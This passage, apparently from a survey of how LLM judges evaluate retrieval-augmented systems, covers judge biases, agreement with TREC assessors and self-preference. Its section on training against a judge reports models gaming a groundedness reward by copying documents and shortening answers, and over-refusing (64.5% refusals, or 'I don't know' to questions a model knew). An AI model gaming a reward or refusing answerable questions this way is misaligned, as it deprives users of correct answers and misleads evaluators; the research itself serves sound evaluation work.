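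A judge's explanations are a poor guide to what affected its decision. GPT-4o's verdicts changed with the date, though its explanations never mentioned it, while Qwen3-235B's explanations often mentioned the author's ethnicity, which hardly changed its verdicts. Across all the labels, the average shift was 18 points for the factual questions and 23 for the stories, which have no correct answer to limit the effect.

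Some of these shifts are reasonable. An explanation of a scientific topic from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge that can't verify the details has some reason to prefer a newer one. An author's education is also some evidence of accuracy, though weak. The shifts would be more troubling if the judge had a reference answer or the source documents to check the content against. This experiment did not test that case, and all six judges are older models.

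RAG evaluations often give the judge extra information of this kind, such as source names, page dates or a record of the system's intermediate steps. In *MARO*, identical answers received different scores depending on which record the judge saw. The system with five agents seemed more accurate than ordinary RAG under the narrowest grading method, but this advantage disappeared under fuller ones. The estimated difference ranged from −0.118 to +0.060, and every confidence interval included zero. An evaluator testing outdated documents has to show the judge the dates, but can remove the system's name and intermediate steps.

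### Training a system against its judge

A flaw in a judge matters more when developers train a system to raise the judge's score, because the training rewards answers that exploit the flaw. Pham and colleagues studied this by training models with a reward for groundedness, equal to the share of an answer's sentences that a checker found supported by the documents.

Copying is an easy way to raise that share. In human labels on RAGTruth, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of those they had copied from the documents. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, s_c the support rate of copied sentences and s_a the support rate of the others, the reward is:

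R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

With the rates from RAGTruth, a model that copies 20% of its sentences scores about 0.90, and one that copies 80% scores 0.96, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

The training used GRPO, a method that generates several answers to each question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers also tried two common defences, a penalty for moving too far from the original model and a penalty for copying. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers:

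| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO, penalty for moving away from the original | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

All three trained versions had a higher reward than the original model but matched fewer reference answers. Plain GRPO produced short, mostly copied answers. The copying penalty stopped the copying, but the model then declined to answer most questions, and two-thirds of its sentences were empty by the test described above.

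Copying the exact sentence from the page may serve a customer well if they want to know the return limit. It was harmful here because the answers left out information while their score rose. Pham and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring each sentence separately and giving credit only if the model had written the sentence itself, the sentence added something to the question, and the documents supported it. At the median across models and datasets, this cut the error rate of self-written sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones.

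In November 2026, Nagori reported a similar failure in RAG systems trained to satisfy easily computed stand-ins for a judge's criteria. The trained systems copied their context and had an accuracy of 0.21 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, compared with 0.51 for the base model.

Training can also spread a judge's mistakes to questions it never graded. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. In one set of runs, the judge was strict and accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98%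 of the questions outside the training set about former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of those declined questions correctly.

The researchers confirmed the cause by changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With a less strict grader, Llama declined 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem, and a majority vote of five judges caused it too, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. By contrast, when a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model mostly learned that answer only for that question. These models answered without documents, so the effect may differ in RAG, but over-refusal rates for each type of question would be more likely to reveal such a loss than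 a single average.

A developer can exploit a judge without training a model. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a report-writing system called Crucible and had it discard any sentence that failed a check with the judge's prompts. In another version, they gave it the list of key facts the judge checks for. They report that a system can reach near-perfect scores when the prompts or key facts leak or are predictable.

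Filtering of this kind can improve the answers, since it also removes real errors, but it can make the judge a poorer measure of the result. In an earlier experiment that Dietz and colleagues describe, a system used an LLM judge of relevance to reorder its search results, and people agreed that the results were better. But the correlation (tau) between the judge's ranking of systems and the human ranking fell from 0.89 on conventional search to 0.63 once systems used judges as components, and to 0.38 among the top ten. A developer who uses one judge during development therefore needs a different one for the final test, with prompts and key facts that the system has never accessed.

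### Answers that get no score

In Nagori's experiment, Ragas returned no score for 28 to 41% of the answers. This can happen when the model extracts no statements from an answer. An average of the remaining scores describes only the answers that Ragas could grade.

Let m be the share of answers without a score, s the average of the scored answers and u the average that the others deserved:

Average over all answers = (1 − m)s + mu

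Error in the reported average = m(s − u)

Suppose 35% of the scores are missing and the rest average 0.90. If the unscored answers would also have averaged 0.90, the reported average is accurate. If they would have averaged 0.40, the average over all answers is 0.725, and the reported figure is 17.5 points too high. The second case is plausible because scores rarely go missing at random. Refusals, fragments and garbled text are more likely to yield no statements than a clear paragraph is.

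Missing scores can also reverse a comparison between systems:

| System | Answers scored | Average of scored answers | If missing answers count as 0 | If missing answers count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Trained | 65% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.94 |

The trained system appears to lead by 10 points, but it could be anywhere from 22 points behind to 15 ahead. Comparing only the questions where both systems have a score doesn't solve this, because it leaves out those where the trained system gave an ungradable answer. In *MARO*, the choice of which answers to score reversed a real comparison between simplified versions of its system and ordinary RAG.

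Counting every missing score as zero penalizes a system for correctly declining to answer. The evaluator has to read a sample of the unscored answers and sort them into correct refusals, unusable text and failures of the grading software.

Some grading tools return a high score when there is nothing to grade. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, whose faithfulness score measures whether an answer contradicts the documents. The version with no documents scored 0.978, higher than the systems with documents (0.893 to 0.902), because there was nothing for its answers to contradict. An evaluator can catch such scores in advance by running the grader on a blank answer, a refusal and an answer with no documents attached.

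## How often language-model judges agree with human judges

Planted errors show whether a judge catches faults the evaluator already knows about. To find out how it handles the answers real systems write, evaluators compare its grades with people's grades for the same answers. They can compare the grades one answer at a time (item-level agreement) or average them for each system and compare the rankings (system-level agreement). A judge can have poor item-level agreement with people even when its system-level agreement is excellent.

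### From chat preferences to factual support

A well-known early result comes from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions for chatbots that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. With ties left out, GPT-4 and people preferred the same one of two replies more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 63% for agreement between people when ties are included.

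Agreement on preferences is weak evidence that a judge can check facts. A customer might prefer "You have 30 days, and you'll get your refund within 5 days" to "30 days", even though refunds take 14 days according to the shop's page. A judge that chose the same reply would agree with her but miss the same error. People can also prefer different replies without anyone being wrong, whereas there is usually a right answer to whether a page supports a sentence.

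JudgeBench, a benchmark from 2024, comes closer to testing whether judges get facts right. The judge sees one correct and one incorrect answer to a hard question, in an area such as mathematics or coding, and has to pick the correct one. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. But GPT-4o is an old model, and it had to solve each problem itself instead of checking an answer against a document.

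### The TREC 2024 support study

The best evidence on RAG comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups run their systems on the same questions and the US standards agency NIST provides trained human assessors. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, a different team from that of *Judging the Judges*) compared these assessors with GPT-4o on 45 submissions. The 36 questions, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, came from search logs and needed long answers.

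Each system had to cite web passages for the sentences in its answer. The assessor and GPT-4o each read a sentence with the first passage it cited, and judged whether the passage gave it full, partial or no support. They graded 10,907 of these pairs.

Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Two measures summarise an answer:

Weighted precision = total support / number of sentences with a citation

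Weighted recall = total support / number of sentences

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The passage cited for one sentence partly supports it, the passage cited for another fully supports it, and the last sentence has no citation. Precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 and recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.50. A system can therefore keep its precision high by citing passages only for sentences they clearly support, but its recall will fall. Precision should also penalise unnecessary citations, but it couldn't here because the graders read only the first citation for each sentence. A sentence with one good citation followed by 19 irrelevant ones would have scored 1.

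For 22 of the questions, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The published figures give this breakdown of the 6,742 pairs:

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: full** | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| **Assessor: partial** | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| **Assessor: none** | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| **Total** | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

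The language-model and human labels matched exactly in 56% of cases, with a kappa of about 0.33. If only full support counts as a pass, agreement rises to 74% and kappa to about 0.47.

GPT-4o graded higher than the human assessors more often than it graded lower (31% of cases, compared with 13%). It chose "no support" for 1,211 citations (18%), while the assessors chose it for 2,338 (35%). The average support score was 0.64 using GPT-4o's grades and 0.53 using the assessors' grades.

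The same labels look much better at the system level. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the 45 submissions was above 0.79 for both precision and recall.

### Anchoring, and who was right

For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Exact agreement rose to 72%, and kappa to about 0.57. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer, may explain the rise, but the labels may also have helped assessors notice text they would have missed. The two groups of questions also differed, so some of the rise may be unrelated to the labels.

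A cleaner test would give the same pairs to assessors with and without the labels, and would include some deliberately wrong labels. Until someone runs that test, evaluators shouldn't treat human grades as independent evidence for a judge if the graders saw its verdicts.

Thakur and colleagues then took about 15 disagreements from each question, 537 in total, and asked another person and another model, Llama 3.1 405B, to grade them:

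| New grader | Assessors had seen GPT-4o's labels | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | No | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Independent person | Yes | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 0.46 | −0.06 |

The sample exaggerates GPT-4o's apparent advantage over the assessors because it contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. The new grader could therefore agree with at most one of them on each pair. Including the many pairs that GPT-4o and the assessor labeled the same would have raised both kappas.

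Where the assessors hadn't seen the labels, the independent person matched GPT-4o in 51% of the disagreements and the assessor in 31%. Disagreements made up 44% of all pairs, so that 20-point gap would be about 9 points over the whole set. Where the assessors had seen the labels, the gap over the whole set would be about 4 points.

The result also depends on the standards of one independent person, who rated half of the sampled pairs as full support. GPT-4o rated about half as partial support, and the assessors rated 47% as no support. The study is good evidence that the assessors made many mistakes, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o made fewer. Llama's agreement with GPT-4o adds little, because both models chose partial support about half the time and may share a tendency toward that label.

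Some of the human mistakes are clear. An assessor marked a sentence giving the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as unsupported, although the passage also said they were 19. Another sentence, about Swift dating Harry Styles, was marked as fully supported, although the passage contained no evidence for it. The researchers suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating "police" and "security specialists" as equivalent, overlooking details at the end of sentences, and counting passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with the sentence.

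### Checking for missing facts

A support score covers only what a system wrote. To measure what the system left out, evaluators can list nuggets, short facts that a good answer should contain. For the question about shoes, the 30-day limit would be a "vital" nugget, and the refund to the original card might be an "okay" one, meaning useful but not essential.

In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated this method for TREC 2024 with a tool called AutoNuggetizer. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents, writes up to 30 nuggets, labels each as vital or okay, and keeps the top 20. It then reads each answer and marks each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that are fully supported.

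The fully automatic scores ranked the 45 submissions much as people did. Tau was 0.887 on 36 questions for which assessors had edited a draft list of nuggets from GPT-4o, and 0.727 on 20 questions for which they had written the list themselves. Part of the difference comes from the smaller number of questions, since tau fell to 0.826 on a subset of 20 questions with edited lists. The rest may be anchoring, because a list that began as GPT-4o's draft will tend to resemble GPT-4o's own list. Still, the assessors did more than approve the drafts, since they spent about an hour per question editing them, compared with about two and a half hours writing a list from scratch.

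Agreement was much weaker when the systems were ranked separately on each question. For the questions with edited lists, the average tau was 0.490. It rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o used the edited lists and only matched nuggets to answers. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic method is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. Having people prepare the nuggets and a model do the matching is a sensible compromise, because people prepare each list only once and can reuse it for any number of systems.

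The study also found that GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors at matching nuggets, which seems to contradict its leniency about citations. Its use of the middle grade explains most of the difference:

| Who matched the edited nuggets | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |

GPT-4o chose "partly supported" almost three times as often as the assessors did. The main nugget score gives no credit for partial support, so this lowered the scores it gave. With half credit, the gap in the average score across all nuggets would shrink from about 8 points to about 2. In the citation study, partial support received half credit, and GPT-4o often chose it where assessors saw no support, which raised the scores it gave. An evaluator who adopts a three-grade scale should check how often the judge uses the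 middle grade before deciding how much credit to give it.

### Newer judges at TREC 2025

TREC 2025 used longer questions and newer judges. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports strong agreement between human and automatic rankings. Tau calculated from the published scores is about 0.84 both for weighted recall across 55 systems, judged by GPT-OSS 120B, and for nugget matching across 20 systems, judged by GPT-4.1. For nugget matching, the human and automatic judging used the same edited nuggets.

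The scores were again too high. GPT-OSS gave all 55 systems a higher recall than the assessors did, averaging 0.55 instead of 0.42. GPT-4.1 also gave all 20 systems higher nugget scores, by about 9 points on average. This is the opposite of the strictness found in 2024, so an evaluator can't carry over a correction from one judge or set of questions to another.

A judge with a tau of 0.84 can also make errors that matter. GPT-OSS put about 8% of all pairs of systems in the wrong order, but about a third of the pairs that were adjacent in the human ranking. The systems' recall ranged from about 0.03 to 0.84, so most pairs were easy to order. A developer choosing between two versions of one system faces the harder comparison, between systems with similar scores. GPT-OSS also raised some systems' scores far more than others. One system rose from 17th place to sixth because the assessors scored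 it 0.48 and GPT-OSS scored it 0.79.

The same pattern appeared when models graded the relevance of retrieved passages from 0 to 4. The best of the 37 sets of automatic labels matched the human assessors' exact grade only 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. But when a group of models graded the passages, the resulting ranking of search systems closely matched the ranking based on human grades.

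A separate TREC 2025 task asked systems to write short reports that help readers decide whether to trust a news article. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B check each report against a list of expected facts. The model's ranking of 26 submissions had a tau of 0.872 with the human ranking. On individual facts, its judgments matched the human ones 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50.

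Raw agreement is misleading here because assessors chose "none" for 86.4% of labels. Zhang and colleagues also report 0.85 on AC1, a measure of agreement that falls less when one label dominates. Kappa is more useful here for checking a judge, because the less common labels determine a report's score.

### How a ranking survives wrong verdicts

Suppose people pass a share p of a system's answers. The judge passes a share a of the answers that people pass, and a share b of those that people fail. Then:

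Judge's pass rate = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

If a and b are the same for every system and a is larger than b, the judge's pass rate rises whenever the human one does, so the ranking stays the same. Take a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones:

| System | People pass | Judge passes | Same verdict on an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 78% |
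| C | 40% | 60% | 72% |

The judge ranks the systems in the correct order even though it misses four in ten bad answers. But because a − b is 0.5, the gaps it measures between systems are half their true size, as are any drops it measures within one system.

The ranking becomes unreliable when the judge is more lenient towards one system than another. If C cites a source in every sentence and the judge therefore passes 70% of its bad answers, C's pass rate becomes 78% and it overtakes B. Judges may also favour systems built on their own model, which would have the same effect.

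A stress test can mislead if b changes with the injected failure. If the judge is more lenient towards false answers that a document supports than towards invented ones, the evaluator might wrongly conclude that missing documents are a bigger problem than false ones.

Agreement also depends on the number of questions. Some of a judge's mistakes raise a system's score on one question and lower it on another, and these largely cancel out over many questions. That helps explain why AutoNuggetizer's tau was 0.887 over the whole set but averaged 0.490 within single questions.

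### Consistent judges and inconsistent people

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, shows that an evaluator without human labels can't trust a judge just because its scores stay the same over several runs. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

| Judge | All three scores identical | Correlation with people | Average error | Average overestimate |
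|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points | 9.5 points |

The nine people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them can't explain the judges' poor results. The study shows that a judge can repeat the same wrong score almost every time. But both judges are old and small, and the answers came from GPT-2, a far weaker model than any current reader, so the study doesn't show how accurate a current frontier judge is.

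Feng and colleagues argue the opposite, that human labels are too unreliable to serve as the standard. They asked 20 graduate students to compare pairs of answers to 50 questions, and showed each pair to two students with the answers in opposite orders. The students' verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of the pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and for 33.2% when one model had written all the answers, which made them closer in quality.

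The researchers propose checking judges for contradictions instead, such as a preference that reverses when the answers swap places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models, contradicted itself on 7.2% of the easier pairs and 25.0% of the harder ones. Those rates are lower than the students', but the comparison favours the model because it was checked against itself, while each student was checked against someone else.

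Consistency checks are still useful for rejecting judges. If a judge's verdict reverses when only the order of the answers changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Across the 13 models, the less consistent ones also made more errors on a benchmark with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89). But a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, so passing the check doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

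The students were also judging overall quality, which is more a matter of opinion than whether a passage supports a sentence. The mistakes at TREC show that people get the narrower question wrong too, but not how often two trained assessors would disagree. Pradeep and colleagues had only one set of human labels to compare with GPT-4o's, and they point out that the usual level of disagreement between assessors is unknown. Without knowing that level, we can't tell how far a kappa of 0.33 is below the achievable maximum.

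Human labels can therefore be wrong, but evaluators can make them more reliable. Two people can grade each answer separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third can settle their disagreements by pointing to the relevant text. Discarding human labels would leave no independent check on errors that many models share.

### What the agreement is good enough for

| Use of the judge | Does the evidence support it? |
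|---|---|
| Ranking many systems of widely varying quality over dozens of questions | Yes, if people check any system that does much better with the judge than expected |
| Choosing between two similar systems | Not without human grading, since GPT-OSS reversed about a third of neighbouring pairs |
| Reporting what share of answers is unsupported | No, because GPT-4o found about half as many unsupported citations as the assessors did |
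| Measuring how much an injected failure lowers a score | Only after checking the judge on answers from both the clean run and the run with the failure |
| Deciding whether one particular answer is right | No, although the judge can help select answers for a person to read |

These conclusions are based mainly on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which newer models have overtaken. A current judge may agree with people more often on single answers, but an evaluator has to measure that agreement on the system being tested. For a stress test, the most useful sample for people to grade includes answers from every condition, with extra answers from conditions where the judge reports few failures. The evaluator can use the human grades to check whether the judge is equally lenient in every condition and to correct its reported failure rates.

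## Whether judges favour their own outputs

An evaluator with access to one strong model may use it both to answer the questions and to grade the answers. If the model passes its own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes, its score will be too high. Researchers call this leniency self-preference bias. The term describes a pattern in the verdicts and doesn't imply that the model has any sense of itself.

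### Separating bias from quality

A judge that gives its own answers higher marks may be right to do so. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 70%, and model A grades both:

| | Model A's answers | Model B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are right | 80% | 70% |
| Right answers that judge A passes | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong answers that judge A passes | 30% | 18% |
| Overall pass rate | 84.4% | 74.0% |

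The judge looks fair because two errors nearly cancel, leaving a gap of 10.4 points, close to the true difference of 10. Leniency towards wrong answers shrinks the better model's lead. If the judge had passed 18% of wrong answers from both models, A's pass rate would have been 82.0% and the gap only 8 points. Self-preference adds the other 2.4 points.

Let b_own and b_other be the shares of its own and of other models' wrong answers that a judge passes, and p the share of its own answers that are right. Then:

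Bias = (b_own − b_other) × (1 − p) = 0.12 × 0.20 = 2.4 points

The bias grows as the model gets more answers wrong, which makes it a particular problem for stress tests. If false documents cut A's accuracy by 50 points, from 80% to 30%, the bias rises to 8.4 points. Judge A would measure a drop of 34 points for its own model, while a judge that passed 18% of all wrong answers would measure a drop of 40.

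A's mistakes may be harder to spot than B's, so the figures of 30% and 18% don't prove bias by themselves. To check, the evaluator can have an outside judge grade the same answers. Suppose it passes 79% of A's answers and 71% of B's. Judge A's pass rate is then 5.4 points higher than the outside judge's for A's own answers, but only 3.0 points higher for B's. The difference of 2.4 points is the self-preference, provided the outside judge doesn't favour either model.

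### Recognition or familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether models prefer their own text because they can recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time. Among the trained models, those that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

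The comparison didn't adjust for the quality of the summaries, but one of its checks works without that adjustment. If two judges compare the same summaries, one written by each of them, and agree on which is better, the probabilities that each picks its own should add up to 1. For these models they added up to more than 1, so each judge was more likely to pick its own summary than the other judge was to pick it.

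On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labelled as its own, even when the label was false. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that labels naming the author shift scores, so a grading prompt should leave out the name of the model that wrote the answer.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that a judge may favour text with low perplexity, meaning text it would have been likely to write, whether or not it recognises the text as its own. In conversations where people had chosen between replies from GPT-4 and another model, GPT-4 as judge agreed with them 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

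That 52-point difference probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs, and the remaining 12% may have included many close calls, where any judge would agree with people less often.

Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they tested their explanation on open models. Most of these models favoured low-perplexity replies more than people did, and to a similar degree whether or not they had written the replies themselves. But low perplexity may not be the whole cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. Self-preference was still clear on coding tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no bias) but had almost vanished on health questions (1.03).

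### Controlling for quality

A judge that can't answer a question is also likely to misjudge other models' answers to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference model's. They measured how often the judge chose its own answer over the better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or worse answer and measured again. In the example above, judge A passes 30% of its own wrong answers. Some earlier methods would count all of that 30% as self-preference, but this method counts only the 12 points above the rate for B.

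They re-ran four earlier experiments this way, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues and one from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which studied open-ended tasks. Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured was left. The results varied widely between judges and tasks:

| Judge and task | Questions | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Difference |
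|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice exams | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple-choice exams | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 73 | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

The 10.4% is the share left after subtracting ordinary grading errors, not the size of the bias. For the first two judges, about 20 points remain, which is large enough to distort a comparison. The result in the last row contradicts the 2024 finding for GPT-4, but it depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were worse.

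Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by comparing only answers that seemed equally good. (This is a different team from the one behind *RAGStress*.) Twenty models answered 100 general questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither answer was its own:

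| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. The quality of a model's answers did not predict its bias.

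The baseline corrects for judges that change their verdict with the order of the answers, but not for answers that are popular with every judge. If most judges preferred LongCat's style, LongCat would often choose its own answers even without a bias towards them. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that its answers were unpopular with most judges. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point margin, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. Checking how often other judges chose the same answers would help separate popularity from self-preference.

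Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four of the most biased models. The judge chose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, and the majority of the five choices decided the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, but by 69.9% for LongCat, so the other three improved much less. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Roytburg and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects.

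### A RAG judge with no detectable bias

The evidence closest to a RAG stress test comes from *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (October 2026). Choi, Hwang and colleagues asked ten models 1,680 questions about a simulated shop's orders, reviews and customer inquiries. Qwen3.6-Plus, one of the ten models, was also the judge. It was given the correct answer to each question and decided whether the model's answer meant the same thing.

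To check for self-preference, the researchers had two outside judges, Muse-Spark-1.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Flash, grade all 16,800 answers again. They then measured how much extra credit the Qwen judge gave its own answers relative to each outside judge. The difference was +0.7 percentage points against Muse-Spark and −1.2 against MiMo, and neither showed a statistically significant bias in Qwen's favour.

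This is stronger evidence than a failure to find an effect in a small sample. Qwen3.6-Plus got about 49% of the questions wrong, so if it had been 12 points more lenient towards its own wrong answers, as in the example above, it would have raised its own score by about 6 points. The test would probably have detected a bias that large, but it could have missed one of about one point.

The grading was also unusually easy. Most of the correct answers were names, numbers, dates or lists, and the judge's verdicts on 2,500 answers agreed almost perfectly with human verdicts (kappa of 0.96). The finding therefore supports using this judge to grade answers to similar questions against reference answers, but not to choose the better of two long explanations.

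*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) also found no self-preference that met its criterion, but its evidence is weaker. Qwen and Granite judges scored advice that two small models, one from each family, gave to dental hygiene students. The researchers compared each judge's preference between the two models with that of a Gemma judge. Five of the 14 comparisons leaned towards the judge's own family, but all five could have been due to chance. With only about 200 answers from each model, some intervals were wide. The interval for the Qwen judge's extra credit to its own family for following instructions ran from −5 to +8 points.

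The two small models had also trained on advice written by Claude. They may therefore write more like Claude and less like other models in their own families, which would weaken any bias that depends on familiar text.

### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how each method defines bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for its own work and for other models' work, but nearly every other judge also rated its work highly. After controlling for quality and for each judge's strictness, the researchers found no significant self-preference on average across ten judges. The judges varied considerably, though, so an average near zero doesn't rule out self-preference in individual judges.

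*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. Since the outside ranking already reflects the answer's quality, this is good evidence that controlling for quality doesn't always remove judges' preference for their own answers. The judges' results also varied depending on whether the researchers measured ranks, scores or wins.

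The task probably matters too. A judge deciding which of two medical answers is more helpful can weigh tone, detail and caution in many defensible ways, and its own answer already reflects one of them. Deciding whether "$11,296.83" matches the reference depends much less on taste.

That suggests the bias should shrink when the judge has a reference answer. Choi's result fits, but neither Choi's study nor DeShong's tests the idea directly. DeShong and colleagues supplied a reference for two of their seven criteria and found no clear bias with or without it. A proper test would have the same judges grade the same answers twice, once with the reference and once without. Detailed criteria alone may not prevent the bias, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found it in judges grading against rubrics.

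A judge given the retrieved documents instead of a reference answer may still pass a wrong answer, even if it doesn't favour its own text. A model that misreads a page when answering a question may misread it in the same way when judging the answer.

### Bias towards related models

Having a different model from the same company do the judging may not prevent this bias. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models from 2024, and no judge graded its own text. On 194 general prompts, each family's judge compared answers from all four families. A win counted as 1 and a tie as half, and a verdict that changed when the answers swapped places counted as a tie.

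The obvious measure is how much more support a judge gives its own family than the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16.0 points and the Yi judge almost none (−0.4). But Qwen's answers were the best overall and Yi's were the worst. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges:

| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
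|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

(The last difference is 3.4 rather than 3.3 because of rounding.) Qwen and Yi were equally biased by this measure. The effect stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for two people's verdicts on a sample of the pairs, although the two agreed only moderately.

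Familiarity again seems to be part of the cause. On average, judges assigned about twice as high a probability to the words in an answer from their own family as to those in an answer from another family. When the researchers added word probability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused 61% of the bias, because related models may also have similar standards for a good answer.

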